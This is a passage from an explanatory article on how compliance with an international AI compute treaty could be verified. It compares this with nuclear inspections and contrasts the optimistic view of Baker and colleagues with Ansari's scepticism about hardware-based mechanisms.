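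The amount of compute that counts as dangerous also keeps changing. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the rough amount at which it can't rule out a bomb, and that number is fairly stable because it depends on physics. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. A fixed limit in a treaty would go out of date, as the EU's threshold does, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the limit they are trying to verify.

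The biggest difference between inspecting nuclear material and inspecting AI is that AI chips are general-purpose. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and uranium enriched for an ordinary power station is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. But AI chips can serve customers and train a forbidden model on the same day, and a single model can be both useful and dangerous. AI inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips computed and then test the result, which brings them much closer to trade secrets and military plans than measuring uranium does. They would also encounter a lot of harmless activity, because ordinary data centres hold medical records, private messages and company accounts unrelated to the treaty.

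Baker and colleagues want to limit this intrusion by monitoring only large-scale compute and using technology that keeps the data confidential. They warn that verification without such limits could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Good verification could also make some controls narrower. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If buyers could prove how they used their chips, the US government might be able to allow more sales.

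### How feasible a treaty looks

Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification. They found a plausible way to address every practical problem they identified, including many ways of cheating. The people-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but they say a cheat could probably get around the device-based layers until research makes substantial progress. Their conclusions come from published work, their own analysis and 18 interviews with experts. This evidence shows that nobody has found an obvious reason why verification must fail, but finding out whether a complete system would withstand a capable government would require building one and letting skilled attackers try to defeat it.

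Ansari is more sceptical, because the hardware that a treaty most needs may arrive only after chipmaking has spread to more countries. The disagreement is mostly about whether verification has to wait for new chips. Ansari reviewed mechanisms in or close to the hardware, while Baker and colleagues put much of their hope in taps and sensors that governments could add to existing data centres. If those devices work, a treaty could start years earlier, but so far the evidence that they do comes mostly from simulations and tests on single chips.

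Domestic rules could help close this gap. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes in which companies volunteer to test the devices, perhaps with government AI institutes. These companies would have less reason to cheat than a hostile state, so a successful pilot would not prove that the devices were ready for a treaty. But it would show how often the devices break, how many false alarms they raise and how much they slow the work. Rival governments would need to know this before they could agree to install them.
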